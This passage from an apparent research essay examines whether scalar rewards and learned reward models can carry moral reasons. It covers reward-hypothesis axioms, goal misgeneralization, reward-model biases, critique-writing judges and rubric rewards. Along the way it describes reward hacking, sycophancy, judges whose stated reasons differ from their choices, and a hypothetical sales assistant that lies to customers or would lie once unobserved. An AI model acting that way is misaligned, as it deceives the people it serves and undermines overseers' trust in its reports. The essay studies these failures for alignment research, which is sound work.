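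The method can fail if the penalties for different faults do not simply add together. Suppose the grader never goes below −2, and a reply that is both false and rude gets −2. Rudeness then lowers the score of a true reply by 1 but doesn't change the score of a false one, and we can't tell from the scores how much of that −2 was for rudeness. The method also needs examples that separate the possible reasons for a penalty. If every false reply in training also cost the customer money, the scores for falsehood would fit a grader who cared only about money.

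### Preferences that a reward function can express

According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of any goal as maximising the expected total of a scalar reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what someone's preferences must be like for this to be true. They start with a person who compares histories, which are sequences of what an agent observed and did. She also compares lotteries that produce one history or another with given probabilities. Her preferences must satisfy five axioms:

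1. Completeness: given any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
3. Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery with the same odds between B and C.
4. Continuity: if B falls between A and C in her ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
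5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t at the start of two histories multiplies the difference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee a utility u for every history, such that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. We could then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. But that reward might depend on everything that had happened earlier. The fifth axiom removes this dependence, so that the utility of a history h with the step t in front of it is

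u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

The reward r(t) now depends on a single step. Researchers call this kind of reward function Markov, and most reinforcement learning uses it. Bowling and colleagues proved that a suitable r and γ exist if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

Some moral views violate these axioms. Consider a grader who would never accept any chance of a lie in return for a sale. She prefers an honest sale to an honest conversation without one, and prefers either to a lie. The fourth axiom requires some lottery between the honest sale and the lie to be exactly as good to her as the honest conversation without a sale. But any lottery with a chance of a lie is worse, and one with no such chance is better. The first axiom is also doubtful in ethics. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether virtues such as justice and mercy are comparable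 at all.

The theorem also implies that if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine the rewards completely, apart from the choice of units. Suppose one developer objects to lies because they show contempt for customers, and another because they lead to lawsuits. If the two rank every history and every lottery in the same order, the same reward function represents both of them. A reward function can therefore represent all of a person's verdicts about conduct without including any of her reasons for them.

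### A task that no reward function expresses

Suppose Ann and Ben have equally doubtful claims to a refund. The shop doesn't mind whether the assistant pays both or neither, but paying only one would be unfair. The assistant handles the two conversations separately and gets a reward for each. The reward is *a* for paying Ann or *a′* for refusing her, and *b* for paying Ben or *b′* for refusing him.

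| Policy | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Pay both | a + b |
| Pay neither | a′ + b′ |
| Pay Ann only | a + b′ |
| Pay Ben only | a′ + b |

The scores of the two fair policies add up to a + a′ + b + b′, and so do the scores of the two unfair ones. Because these sums are equal, no choice of rewards can make both fair policies score higher than both unfair ones.

The example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), except that the acceptable policies there take a different action in each of two situations. Another of the paper's examples is the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, where any direction will do. Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no matching reward function.

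The difficulty goes away if the reward for Ben's conversation can depend on what happened in Ann's. Bowling and colleagues trace the difficulty to the fifth axiom, which such preferences violate, and report that adding the missing information to the state solves it. So the limit comes more from what the state records than from the reward being a single number. This matters for moral criticism because what makes an act wrong is often a fact about another occasion, such as an earlier promise or how someone else was treated.

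Abel and colleagues also give an example in which two policies differ only in a situation that never arises. Similarly, two assistants could both treat every customer honestly, though one would start lying if supervisors stopped reading its conversations. If supervisors never stop, the two earn identical rewards under any reward function. Bowling and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that policies are equally good if they lead to the same histories. That assumption is reasonable for someone who wants results, but it is harder to accept on Scanlon's or Hieronymi's account, in which blame responds to an agent's attitudes, because agents with the same record can have different attitudes.

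### Several numbers instead of one

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) replaces the single reward with several, each with a minimum total. A policy is acceptable if it reaches every minimum. Two rewards are enough for the case of Ann and Ben. Paying Ann adds 1 to the first total and takes 1 from the second, paying Ben does the reverse, and the minimum for each is −0.5. Paying both or neither leaves each total at 0, which is acceptable. Paying only one customer leaves one total at −1, which is below the minimum.

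Miura proved that such a set of scores exists for any division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable, provided the policies do not involve chance and no acceptable policy behaves exactly like an unacceptable one. In the example, the scores have natural meanings, since the first rules out favouring Ben and the second rules out favouring Ann. But the general proof allows up to one score for each unacceptable policy, and these scores may not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason.

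Vamplew and colleagues defend separate rewards on broader grounds. They were replying to a 2021 paper by David Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, which proposed that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and its associated abilities. Silver and colleagues accepted that agents have several objectives but held that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of them. Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighting rules out some good compromises. Suppose one policy scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, another scores 0 for honesty and 10 for kindness, and a third scores 4 for both. Someone who wants to avoid doing very badly on either might choose the third. But if the two weights add up to 1, the third policy's weighted total is always 4 and one of the others always gets at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the third.

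A single number defined as the lower of the two totals could still favour the compromise, so this example counts against weighted sums but not against every scalar. Strict priorities are a more serious problem. Vamplew and colleagues point out that a scalar cannot represent some orderings in which one value always comes first, as honesty does for the grader who would accept no risk of a lie.

They also argue that separate rewards help an agent adapt. If a shop decided that honesty should count for more, an agent that had learned about honesty and sales separately could reweigh them almost immediately. An agent trained on the total would have to learn again, because the total doesn't show how much came from honesty.

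### The same verdicts on different grounds

Two reward functions can assign the same rewards throughout training even though they penalize different things. In the table below, one function penalizes falsehoods, and the other penalizes leaving the customer worse off than if the assistant had said nothing.

| Reply | Falsehood | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Denies a refund that the shop owes | −1 | −1 |
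| Says that a dangerous kettle is safe | −1 | −1 |
| Explains how to claim a refund | 0 | 0 |
| Correctly says that no refund is due | 0 | 0 |
| New case: falsely says that a recall ends tonight, so that a customer stops putting off the return of a dangerous kettle | −1 | 0 |

The first four replies make up the training set, and an assistant could earn full marks on it by avoiding either falsehoods or harm. The two aims differ only on the helpful lie. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two objectives if the same policies are best for both there, and proves that training in one can produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective elsewhere.

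Adding a few helpful lies to the training set might not be enough. If they appear in one conversation in a thousand, an assistant that gets all of them wrong loses only 0.001 reward per conversation on average, which may have little effect on training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore proposes judging a policy by its largest shortfall from the best possible result in the same situation, rather than by its average reward. A rare case then counts as much as a common one. In experiments, this made agents more likely to learn the intended goal, though they still sometimes learned the wrong one.

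More cases can distinguish two rules that disagree on some case, but not two moral theories that give the same verdict on every case. Philosophers have discussed the possibility of such theories under the name "consequentializing".

Consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. It seems to conflict with theories that forbid me to lie even if my lie would prevent five other people from lying. In 1993, James Dreier suggested that we can restate such theories in consequentialist form if the ranking of outcomes may differ from person to person. Relative to me, an outcome in which I lie could rank below one in which five others do. If I then aim for the outcome that ranks highest relative to me, I won't lie.

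A reward function works in much the same way. The sales assistant loses reward for its own lies but not for other assistants' lies, so it has no incentive to lie to prevent theirs. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, observes that teaching ethics by attaching numbers to outcomes fits naturally with consequentialism. If Dreier is right, this method can also reproduce the verdicts of rival theories.

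Campbell Brown argued in 2011 that some theories can't be treated this way. Brown's definition of consequentialism requires the same ranking for everyone, which rules out Dreier's device. The definition also rules out theories with genuine dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. Rewards can't represent such dilemmas either. A grader could give −1 to every possible reply, but training would then treat all of them as equally good choices.

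Other critics accept that the verdicts match but deny that the translation preserves the original theory. Someone who believes a lie wrongs the person deceived does not believe it is wrong because its outcome ranks low relative to the liar. Paul Hurley points out that the translation also works in reverse, since we could restate consequentialism as a theory of duty whose only duty is to bring about the best outcome. Matching verdicts would then be no evidence for either explanation. Some philosophers regard the consequentialist version as only a convenient notation, and that seems a good description of a reward function too.

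### What agents learn from ambiguous rewards

In experiments, agents have often learned the wrong reason for correct rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game about getting past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin gave a reward of 10 and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end, still avoiding the obstacles skillfully. Every reward in training had been correct, but "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards. The researchers called this goal misgeneralization.

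The remedy required surprisingly little change to training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level would pursue coins anywhere. Both results support the argument from contrasting cases. Mazes required more variation, however. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept using location as a guide until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

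Without a contrasting case, something other than the reward must determine what the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues rewarded another agent for reaching a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it was mostly following colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) rewarded agents for reaching objects such as a red cross and tested them with hundreds of pairs of objects. Their agents relied more on shape than on colour. Neither preference was a mistake about the reward, because the reward had not distinguished colour from shape.

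Brown and Young's agents were also fairly consistent. A single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would favour in about 90% of pairs not used to calculate the scores, though training had not rewarded consistency. Many of the agents were trained in two stages, each with a different goal. The first goal still influenced them after the second stage, even when it was no longer relevant. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned much less about the new feature. Reversing the order of the stages could significantly change what an agent ended up pursuing. So an agent's goals may depend on the order of its corrections as well as their content.

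Language models can make the same kind of mistake. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model earned rewards on questions whose correct answer was always A. The rewards were accurate, but the model learned to choose answers by position. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that when a reward does not fully specify the intended behaviour, the training data and the model's existing tendencies determine what training reinforces.

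In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed those tendencies. They trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same taste in cheese. The reason was affordability in one set and an association with America in the other. They then trained both copies on identical conversations expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, while the second was more likely to endorse pro-American political positions.

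The cheese conversations were examples to imitate, not rewards, so the experiment doesn't show directly what a reward function can teach. But it separates verdicts from reasons unusually well. The two copies were trained on the same verdicts and learned different lessons, because the reasons came from outside those conversations.

### Goodness, wrongness and reasons

Knoks and Slavkovik ask which moral terms could describe a reward, and sort the candidates into four main classes. The first is deontic terms, such as "right", "wrong" and "required", and the second is evaluative terms, such as "good", "bad" and "better". The third concerns whether a response is fitting. Giving to Doctors Without Borders because people are dying is a fitting response, but giving because most doctors have brown eyes is not. The fourth covers reasons for and against.

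Evaluative terms come in degrees and allow for a neutral middle, while deontic terms do neither. One act can be slightly better than another, but on the standard view that Knoks and Slavkovik adopt, it can't be slightly more wrong. Rewards also come in degrees, and a reward of zero is naturally neutral, so Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that a reward can't stand for rightness, wrongness or fittingness. They think that in reinforcement learning, an action is right if it belongs to the best policy, even if its own reward is negative.

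This leaves reasons and goodness. Knoks and Slavkovik first consider whether a negative reward could be a reason against an act. Such a reason would count toward the overall verdict without settling it. They see two problems with this idea. Most acts have several reasons for and against them, but each act gets only one reward. Reasons also come in different kinds, such as promises and harms, and it isn't obvious that they can always be added up.

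They also consider reading a reward as an amount of goodness or badness in some respect. This has a similar problem, because it leaves only one respect in which anything can be good. Smoking a cigarette is pleasant but bad for your health, and going for a run is uncomfortable but healthy, yet a standard reward function gives each a single number. A reward function devoted entirely to morality would likewise allow only one kind of moral reason.

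The argument from degrees seems hasty, because a reward function can use two numbers to mark a distinction that doesn't come in degrees. A grader could use only 0 for acceptable replies and −1 for wrong ones. An average of −0.5 would then mean that half the replies were wrong, without implying that any single reply was partly wrong.

The claim about kinds of reason is partly right, because many kinds of reason can affect a single reward. But the reward doesn't show what those reasons were, just as a £40 total on a supermarket bill doesn't show that the basket held bread and wine.

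Comparing cases can recover some of the information lost in the total. In the case of the person who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner in order to save a drowning child, suppose the rescue adds 100 to the reward and the broken promise subtracts 5, for a total of 95. A rescue with no promise at stake would receive 100, and the difference shows that the promise still counted for something. The comparison recovers more than Knoks and Slavkovik's argument suggests, though it works only if the promise counts for the same amount in other situations. The 5 also doesn't show that somebody is owed an apology, or who that person is.

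Knoks and Slavkovik point out that "why?" has two levels. At the first, a contributory reason explains an overall verdict, as when a donation is right because people are dying. The second level asks why people's dying is a reason to donate. A utilitarian would cite the consequences, and a Kantian would cite respect for human dignity. Contrasting cases could teach a learner that people's dying is a reason to donate, but they would not teach it why, because both theories can accept that reason.

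### Designs that keep reasons separate

Several researchers have tried to preserve more of a moral judgment than a single number can hold. Each design keeps some of the four parts of what blame expresses: the act, the expectation it breached, the will behind it and what it means for others.

*Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent with two reward functions, one for its task and one for ethics. For example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish blocking the path. It can throw the rubbish aside and risk hitting someone, or lose time taking it to a bin. With two rewards, the designer can tell an ethical fault from a practical one, so the rewards preserve some information about which expectation the agent breached. However, the method then combines the two into a single function,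 because agents learn more easily from one. The combined function gives ethics priority, but the agent no longer receives the ethical reward separately.

A 2026 design by Rodriguez-Soto and others, which Knoks and Slavkovik discuss, keeps a separate reward for each value and ranks the values in a fixed order. The agent maximises the reward for the top value first, then the next, and so on. A low reward for one value shows that an act violated that value, which largely identifies the expectation breached. Knoks and Slavkovik object that the order never changes. Saving a child matters more than keeping a dinner promise, but in other situations a promise may matter more than someone's welfare.

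Sagar's *Patronus* labels actions in text games by five moral foundations, much the same categories that Timmerman used, to distinguish why an action is immoral. Earlier systems with a single moral score could not do this. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal. For each foundation, the program subtracts the virtue from the vice and multiplies the result by a weight, then adds the five results to get a penalty. As in Timmerman's system, different wrongs can get the same total. With equal weights, an act that harms one person out of loyalty to another receives no penalty, because the vice and the virtue cancel. Researchers can see from the labels which expectation was breached, but the agent chooses its actions by the total.

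*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) goes further and gives moral corrections in a form other than reward. Its imaginary agent delivers parcels across a narrow bridge. People sometimes fall into the water and drown unless the agent pulls them out, and the agent can also knock people off the bridge. Ordinary rewards teach it to deliver parcels. A separate moral judge, who may be a person, watches for wrongdoing and responds by stating what the agent should have done and the fact that made it a duty.

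Suppose someone is drowning, someone else is blocking the bridge, and the agent waits. The judge replies that the agent should have rescued the first person because that person was drowning. The agent adds the rule "if someone is drowning, rescue them" if it doesn't already have it, and ranks it above the rule it had followed, "if someone is on the bridge, wait". From then on, a filter removes any action that conflicts with the agent's highest-ranking duties, and the agent chooses among the rest. Baum and colleagues described the design without testing it. Dargasz later built a first working version, which learned such rules from corrections and acted on them in simulated bridge worlds.

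A judge of this kind could tell the sales assistant, "You should have explained how to claim, because the customer was owed a refund." This covers the act, the expectation breached and the normative reason. The assistant could then apply the rule to toasters without waiting for enough contrasting cases. However, developers have to supply a list of morally relevant facts in advance, and the agent has to be able to recognise them. The agent's priorities can also become too general. An agent that always ranks rescue first would push one person off the bridge to reach another. Dargasz considers this arguably justifiable, but many people would not.

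The judge sees only the situation, the relevant facts and what the agent did. In version A of the refund case, the assistant lied to protect a sales target, and in version B, it misread the policy. In both, the shop owed a refund and the assistant denied it, so the judge would send the same correction. That correction leaves out the assistant's motive and whether customers can still trust it. Developers could add facts about the assistant's reasoning to the relevant facts, such as whether it had weighed the sales target against the customer's claim. The judge would then need reliable evidence of what the assistant had weighed, which its written reasoning might not provide.

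## Do learned reward models hold reasons or only scores?

Most language models get their rewards from a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of replies, rather than from a judge who states the reason for each correction. People often had good reasons for those choices, so the reward model may have learned some of the reasons along with the preferences.

### Fitting scores to choices

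The usual method comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first reply:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the replies score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.22), or about 0.82.

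A reward model is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that produces a single number (*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, 2025). Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by reducing −log P, where P is the probability the model gives to the person's choice. This pushes the chosen reply's score up and the other's down, each with strength 1 − P. For replies that score 2.0 and 0.5, the strength is 0.18 if the person chose the higher-scoring reply and 0.82 if they chose the other. A surprising choice therefore changes the model more than an expected one, but the person contributes only which reply they picked.

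The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both gives 12.0 and 10.5, and the probability is still 0.82. Zero is not a neutral point on this scale, so a negative score doesn't mean anyone thought the reply was bad. People usually compare replies to the same question. Their choices don't directly show how a lie in one conversation compares with a mocking remark in another, so the model has to extrapolate.

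The difference between two replies' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one to the other, which isn't the same as how much worse the other one is. Suppose 95 people in 100 reject a reply that misspells the customer's name. The formula gives a difference of log(95/5), or 2.9. If a lie is so plausible that only 60 in 100 choose the honest reply over it, the difference is log(60/40), or 0.4. The misspelling is then penalized about seven times as heavily as the lie, because more people noticed it.

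### Where the grounds drop out

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) states, "Preference labels indicate which response is preferred but not why." Suppose a shop gives refunds on kettles, and its assistant drafts two replies to a customer's question about returning one. The first says, "No refund, as you'd know if you had read the terms." The second says, "You can return it within thirty days." One annotator rejects the first reply because it is a lie, and another rejects it because it is rude. The dataset records only the question, the two replies and which one each annotator chose, so both choices have the same effect on the reward model.

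More comparisons can help, as they did with hand-written reward functions, but they help less when annotators choose for different reasons. Suppose half of the annotators care only about honesty and half only about courtesy, and they compare a polite lie with a rude truth. Their choices split evenly, so the two replies get equal scores. The choices would look the same if every annotator thought the two faults equally bad and picked at random.

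The language model a reward model is built on fills some of the gaps in the preference data, so a score can express values that no annotator supplied. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Llama and Gemma. The Llama models tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement, while the Gemma models favoured words about communion, such as warmth towards others. More preference data reduced the difference in some cases, but in one kind of reward model it was still striking after more than 630,000 comparisons.

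### What the score depends on

Just before it produces a score, a reward model has converted the conversation and the reply into a long list of numbers, its final internal state. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, writes the last step as

r = w · h + b

where h is that state, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. In the Skywork reward model that Nadaf studied, h contains 4,096 numbers. The score measures how far h extends in the one direction given by w, and differences at right angles to w don't affect it. A lie and a jibe could put the model into very different states and still score the same, so a reward model might represent much more about a reply's faults than its score reveals.

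Changing one thing about a reply and checking whether the score moves can show what the score depends on. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to five reward models, four of them at or near the state of the art. It compared the scores of three generated answers to school mathematics problems: a correct answer, an incorrect one of similar length (about 180 words) and a correct one padded to about 480 words. An older model barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

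Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues also tested questions that a model answered correctly when the user expressed no view. When the user suggested a wrong answer on these questions, the models favoured it 24% to 63% of the time. In the refund case, a reward model like these might well prefer an assistant that agreed with a customer who wrongly believed the shop never refunds kettles.

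It is harder to say when such a dependence is a mistake. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), a plain Bradley–Terry model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with length. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that some of the correlation between length and reward reflects real informativeness, because longer answers often contain more useful information. To that extent, length is a proxy for a good reason to prefer an answer.

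Fein and colleagues tried to remove the biases from inside the models. They found the direction for length by subtracting the average internal state for concise answers from the average for padded ones, then deleted that direction from every state. This worked reasonably well for length, for expressions of uncertainty and for a bias towards answers in certain positions in a list. It failed for agreement with the user, because the models then favoured agreement less even when the user was right. If the models had separate internal quantities for "this is true" and "the user thinks so", deleting the second should have left the first intact. The two were mixed, at least in the directions the researchers could find.

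### What a feature shows

Other researchers look for something inside the model that resembles a reason. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one text. People or other models then label each feature based on the texts that activate it. *SparseRM* (2025) applied this method to a Gemma model and picked out the features that best separated preferred answers from rejected ones on a truthfulness test. The top ten included features labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Negation or disagreement".

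If the first of these became active when the model read the kettle lie, that would not show that the reply got a low score because it was untrue, since the label could be misleading. A feature that responds to people calling things false would get the same label as one that responds to falsehoods. The model can tell that "No refund is available" is false only by comparing it with the refund policy.

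Even a feature with the right label may have little influence on the score. Nadaf split the scores of two reward models into contributions from 64 components, then measured how much each score changed when a component's activity was replaced with its activity for a different reply. Components with larger contributions did not tend to have larger effects, with average rank correlations of −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. In one example, the last layers appeared to contribute most, but replacing their activity made almost no difference to the score. The first layers had the largest effects, although they contributed little. The test used only three pairs of replies per model, so the exact figures are unreliable, but it is a good reason not to treat a contribution as a cause.

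Nadaf also intervened on the Skywork model by adding the direction for a concept to its internal state. Each unit of "agreement" added raised the score by about one point, compared with 0.77 for "confidence" and 0.71 for "hedging". Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so these directions probably contain something more general than their names suggest.

Suppose a feature passed all these tests, so that it became active for false replies and lowered their scores. A reply's falsehood, which is a normative reason against it, would then also explain its low score. *RewardExplainer* (2026) works towards this kind of explanation by learning to explain a reward model's preferences from how they respond to altered replies. But the feature would be equally active in versions A, B and C, where the assistant lied, misread the policy or trusted a forged document, because the reply is false in all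 three. To represent what the assistant was to blame for, the reward model would also need to represent what the assistant knew and was trying to do.

### Judges that write critiques

Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique before they choose between two replies. General-purpose language models can do the same job. Such a model might write, "Reply 1 denies a refund that the customer is owed," and then choose reply 2. It can state reasons clearly, but they may differ from the reasons people would give, and they may have little to do with its choice.

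Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often AI judges make the right choice but give a flawed critique. They used HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose between replies and explained their choices. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. Among correct choices, the critique was flawed in 26.1% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 33.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.2% for RM-R1, a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. In one example, a judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It called both factually correct and preferred the first for its structure, whereas a person had preferred the first because the second contained historical errors.

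The same researchers found that models hardly ever reached the right answer to mathematics problems by invalid reasoning. A judge, by contrast, has only two options, so it will be right half the time even if it guesses.

These percentages depend on how the critiques were compared. Wang, Wang and colleagues checked the method against 49 critiques they had labelled by hand, and the best version of the comparison based on people's main criticisms agreed with their labels 92% of the time. Some of the "flawed" critiques may therefore have been sound. A judge can also give a good reason that the annotator didn't mention, since there are often several reasons against a reply.

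A month later, *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more detailed measure. GPT-5 broke the human explanations for 1,000 comparisons from the same dataset into separate, specific criticisms, 4.4 per comparison on average. Each judge listed its own reasons, and another model matched the two lists one to one. The score, "rationale consistency", is the average share of the human criticisms that the judge recovered.

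In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, chose the reply that people had preferred. o3 pointed out that the other reply went over the limit and never named the game, and it gave three of the four criticisms that people had made. o3-mini praised the better reply's emojis and clear labels, and gave none of those criticisms. Across 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the best score was only about 0.4.

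Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained judges in two ways. They rewarded one group for choosing correctly. For the other group, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones.

| | Reasons matched, general test | Reasons matched, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the choice only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Reward for the choice and the reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

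Both groups learned to choose correctly at nearly the same rate during training, but judges rewarded only for their choices became worse at explaining them. The share of their reasons that praised one reply without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if they were choosing first and justifying the choice afterwards. Rewarding the reasons almost eliminated this habit. However, the better match with human reasons barely carried over to creative writing, which the training hadn't covered.

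When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the judges made choices that contradicted their own critiques. A judge can therefore learn to produce the right reasons without basing its choices on them, so a good match with human reasons is weak evidence about why it chose as it did.

The judges in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger models released since may well match people's reasons more often. But the training result depends less on how new the model is, because rewarding only choices does little to keep any judge checking the details.

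### How the critique becomes a score

Suppose a judge reads the reply in version A and writes, "The assistant told a customer who was owed a refund that there was none." It then gives the reply −1. Like a human grader's unstated reasons, the sentence has no effect on the update in ordinary reinforcement learning, which uses only the −1. Human annotators' reasons disappear when they choose a reply, whereas a judge's reasons can survive until it produces a score. For the assistant, the result is the same. (Training on the critique's text avoids this, but it is a different method.)

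Reasons can still improve the scores. Wang, Wang and colleagues trained one judge with a bonus for critiques that resembled human ones and another without the bonus, then used each to train a language model. In comparisons judged by other models, the model trained with the first judge won 52% of the time and lost 39%, with the rest ties. In a similar test by Wang, Liu and colleagues, training a judge on reasons raised the resulting model's creative-writing score from 62% to 69%. A judge that checks whether the customer was owed a refund will penalize the right replies more often than one that looks for emojis. The assistant benefits from the judge's better reasons, but it still receives only a score.

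However, the judges also learned from single numbers. The judge in the last row of the table received a higher number when its list of reasons was closer to the human one, and over many comparisons it learned to list more of the reasons that people give. Nobody showed it which reasons it had missed, so it had to infer from the pattern of rewards what made a good list. Scalar rewards can therefore teach a model to state reasons, provided that whatever calculates the reward has access to them.

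### Scoring each criterion separately

A judge can preserve more of its reasons by scoring conduct against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, instead of giving only one overall score. A rubric for the sales assistant might include "states the refund policy correctly" and "does not belittle the customer". A low score on the first criterion and a high score on the second would show what was wrong much better than a total would.

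Gaebler and colleagues used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a rubric of this kind with 329 criteria, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They used 89 of these in their experiments and estimated the weights from models' rankings of replies. Because the reward was an explicit weighted sum, they could see how each criterion affected it. For one model, the estimated weight on sycophancy was positive, which they corrected because the constitution discourages sycophancy. Stronger penalties on sycophancy made the trained models' ratings of a text depend much less on whether the user had claimed to like it.

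Their test for sycophancy is relevant to blame because it tries to detect what influenced a reply. Agreement with a user may be sincere, so the judge also looks at new replies to the same question with the user's opinion removed. A developer could test the sales assistant the same way by deleting the sales target from its instructions. The assistant in version A would probably stop denying the refund, while the one in version B, which had misread the policy, would make the same mistake again. A rubric can therefore include some evidence about motive that a judge couldn't get from the words of a single reply.

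But a criterion's score may not depend on what the criterion describes. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only remarked that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gave it credit. To see how common this was, Fan and Yoon had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied a criterion from 1,000 replies that had earned credit for it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Stronger judges might do better than these small, cheap models, but developers often choose cheap judges because training requires so many scores. Fan and Yoon's remedy was to score whether the reply met the criterion, whether it contained the required content and whether the evidence supported it, then limit the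 credit for that criterion to the lowest of the three scores.

Even accurate scores on individual criteria are usually used only to calculate the reward. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) train a model on rubrics for scientific questions and write, "The optimizer does not receive separate per-criterion gradients". It receives only the weighted sum, which does not show how an answer scored on each criterion. The rubric still makes that sum more accurate, because a partly correct answer earns partial credit and independent scoring errors tend to cancel out. With four equally weighted criteria, the variance of the error in the total is a quarter of what it would be with one.

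The sum can also hide faults altogether. Suppose the assistant writes four replies, and the rubric gives equal weight to honesty and courtesy.

| Replies | Honest | Polite | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two explain the refund but add a jibe | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two politely deny the refund | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The judge has found a fault in every reply, but the assistant learns nothing because all the rewards are equal. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding rewards before normalising them discards information about the trade-offs between them. The method in *GDPO* normalises each reward before adding them, which often preserves more of this information. It doesn't help here because each reply would get +1 for one criterion and −1 for the other, which sum to zero.

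*CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the separate scores to assign credit within a reply. It first calculates how much each criterion adds to or subtracts from the reply's advantage. For a reply that explains the refund but includes a jibe, honesty adds 0.25 and courtesy subtracts 0.25. To decide where each amount should go, it runs the model over the reply with and without the criterion in its prompt. Tokens where the criterion changes the model's predictions most get more of the credit or penalty. If the explanation and the jibe were equally long and this worked perfectly, every token in the explanation would get +0.5 and every token in the jibe −0.5, so the assistant would learn to keep the explanation and drop the jibe.

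Such conflicts were common when Zhu, Ma and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on medical and scientific questions. At least one criterion went against the overall advantage in 55% of medical replies and 50% of scientific ones. Their method raised the average score on seven tests from 55.3% to 64.5%, while an ordinary rubric reward raised it to 60.3%. On the medical questions, the model trained with their method met 46% of the criteria it had originally failed, compared with 37% under the ordinary reward. When the researchers shuffled the credit among the words of each reply, the average fell to 53.1%, below the score before training.

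This is the best evidence that separate scores can preserve part of a reason. The text of the criterion affects which words the penalty falls on, so the update receives more than a total. That may be all the assistant needs in version D, where it gave a true answer with a jibe. Version A, where the assistant lied, and version B, where it misread the policy, are harder. A rubric could include the test with the sales target removed, which version A would fail and version B would pass. But in both versions the penalties would probably fall on the same words, "No refund is available", and the program would add them together. The lie would then differ from the misreading only in getting a larger penalty.

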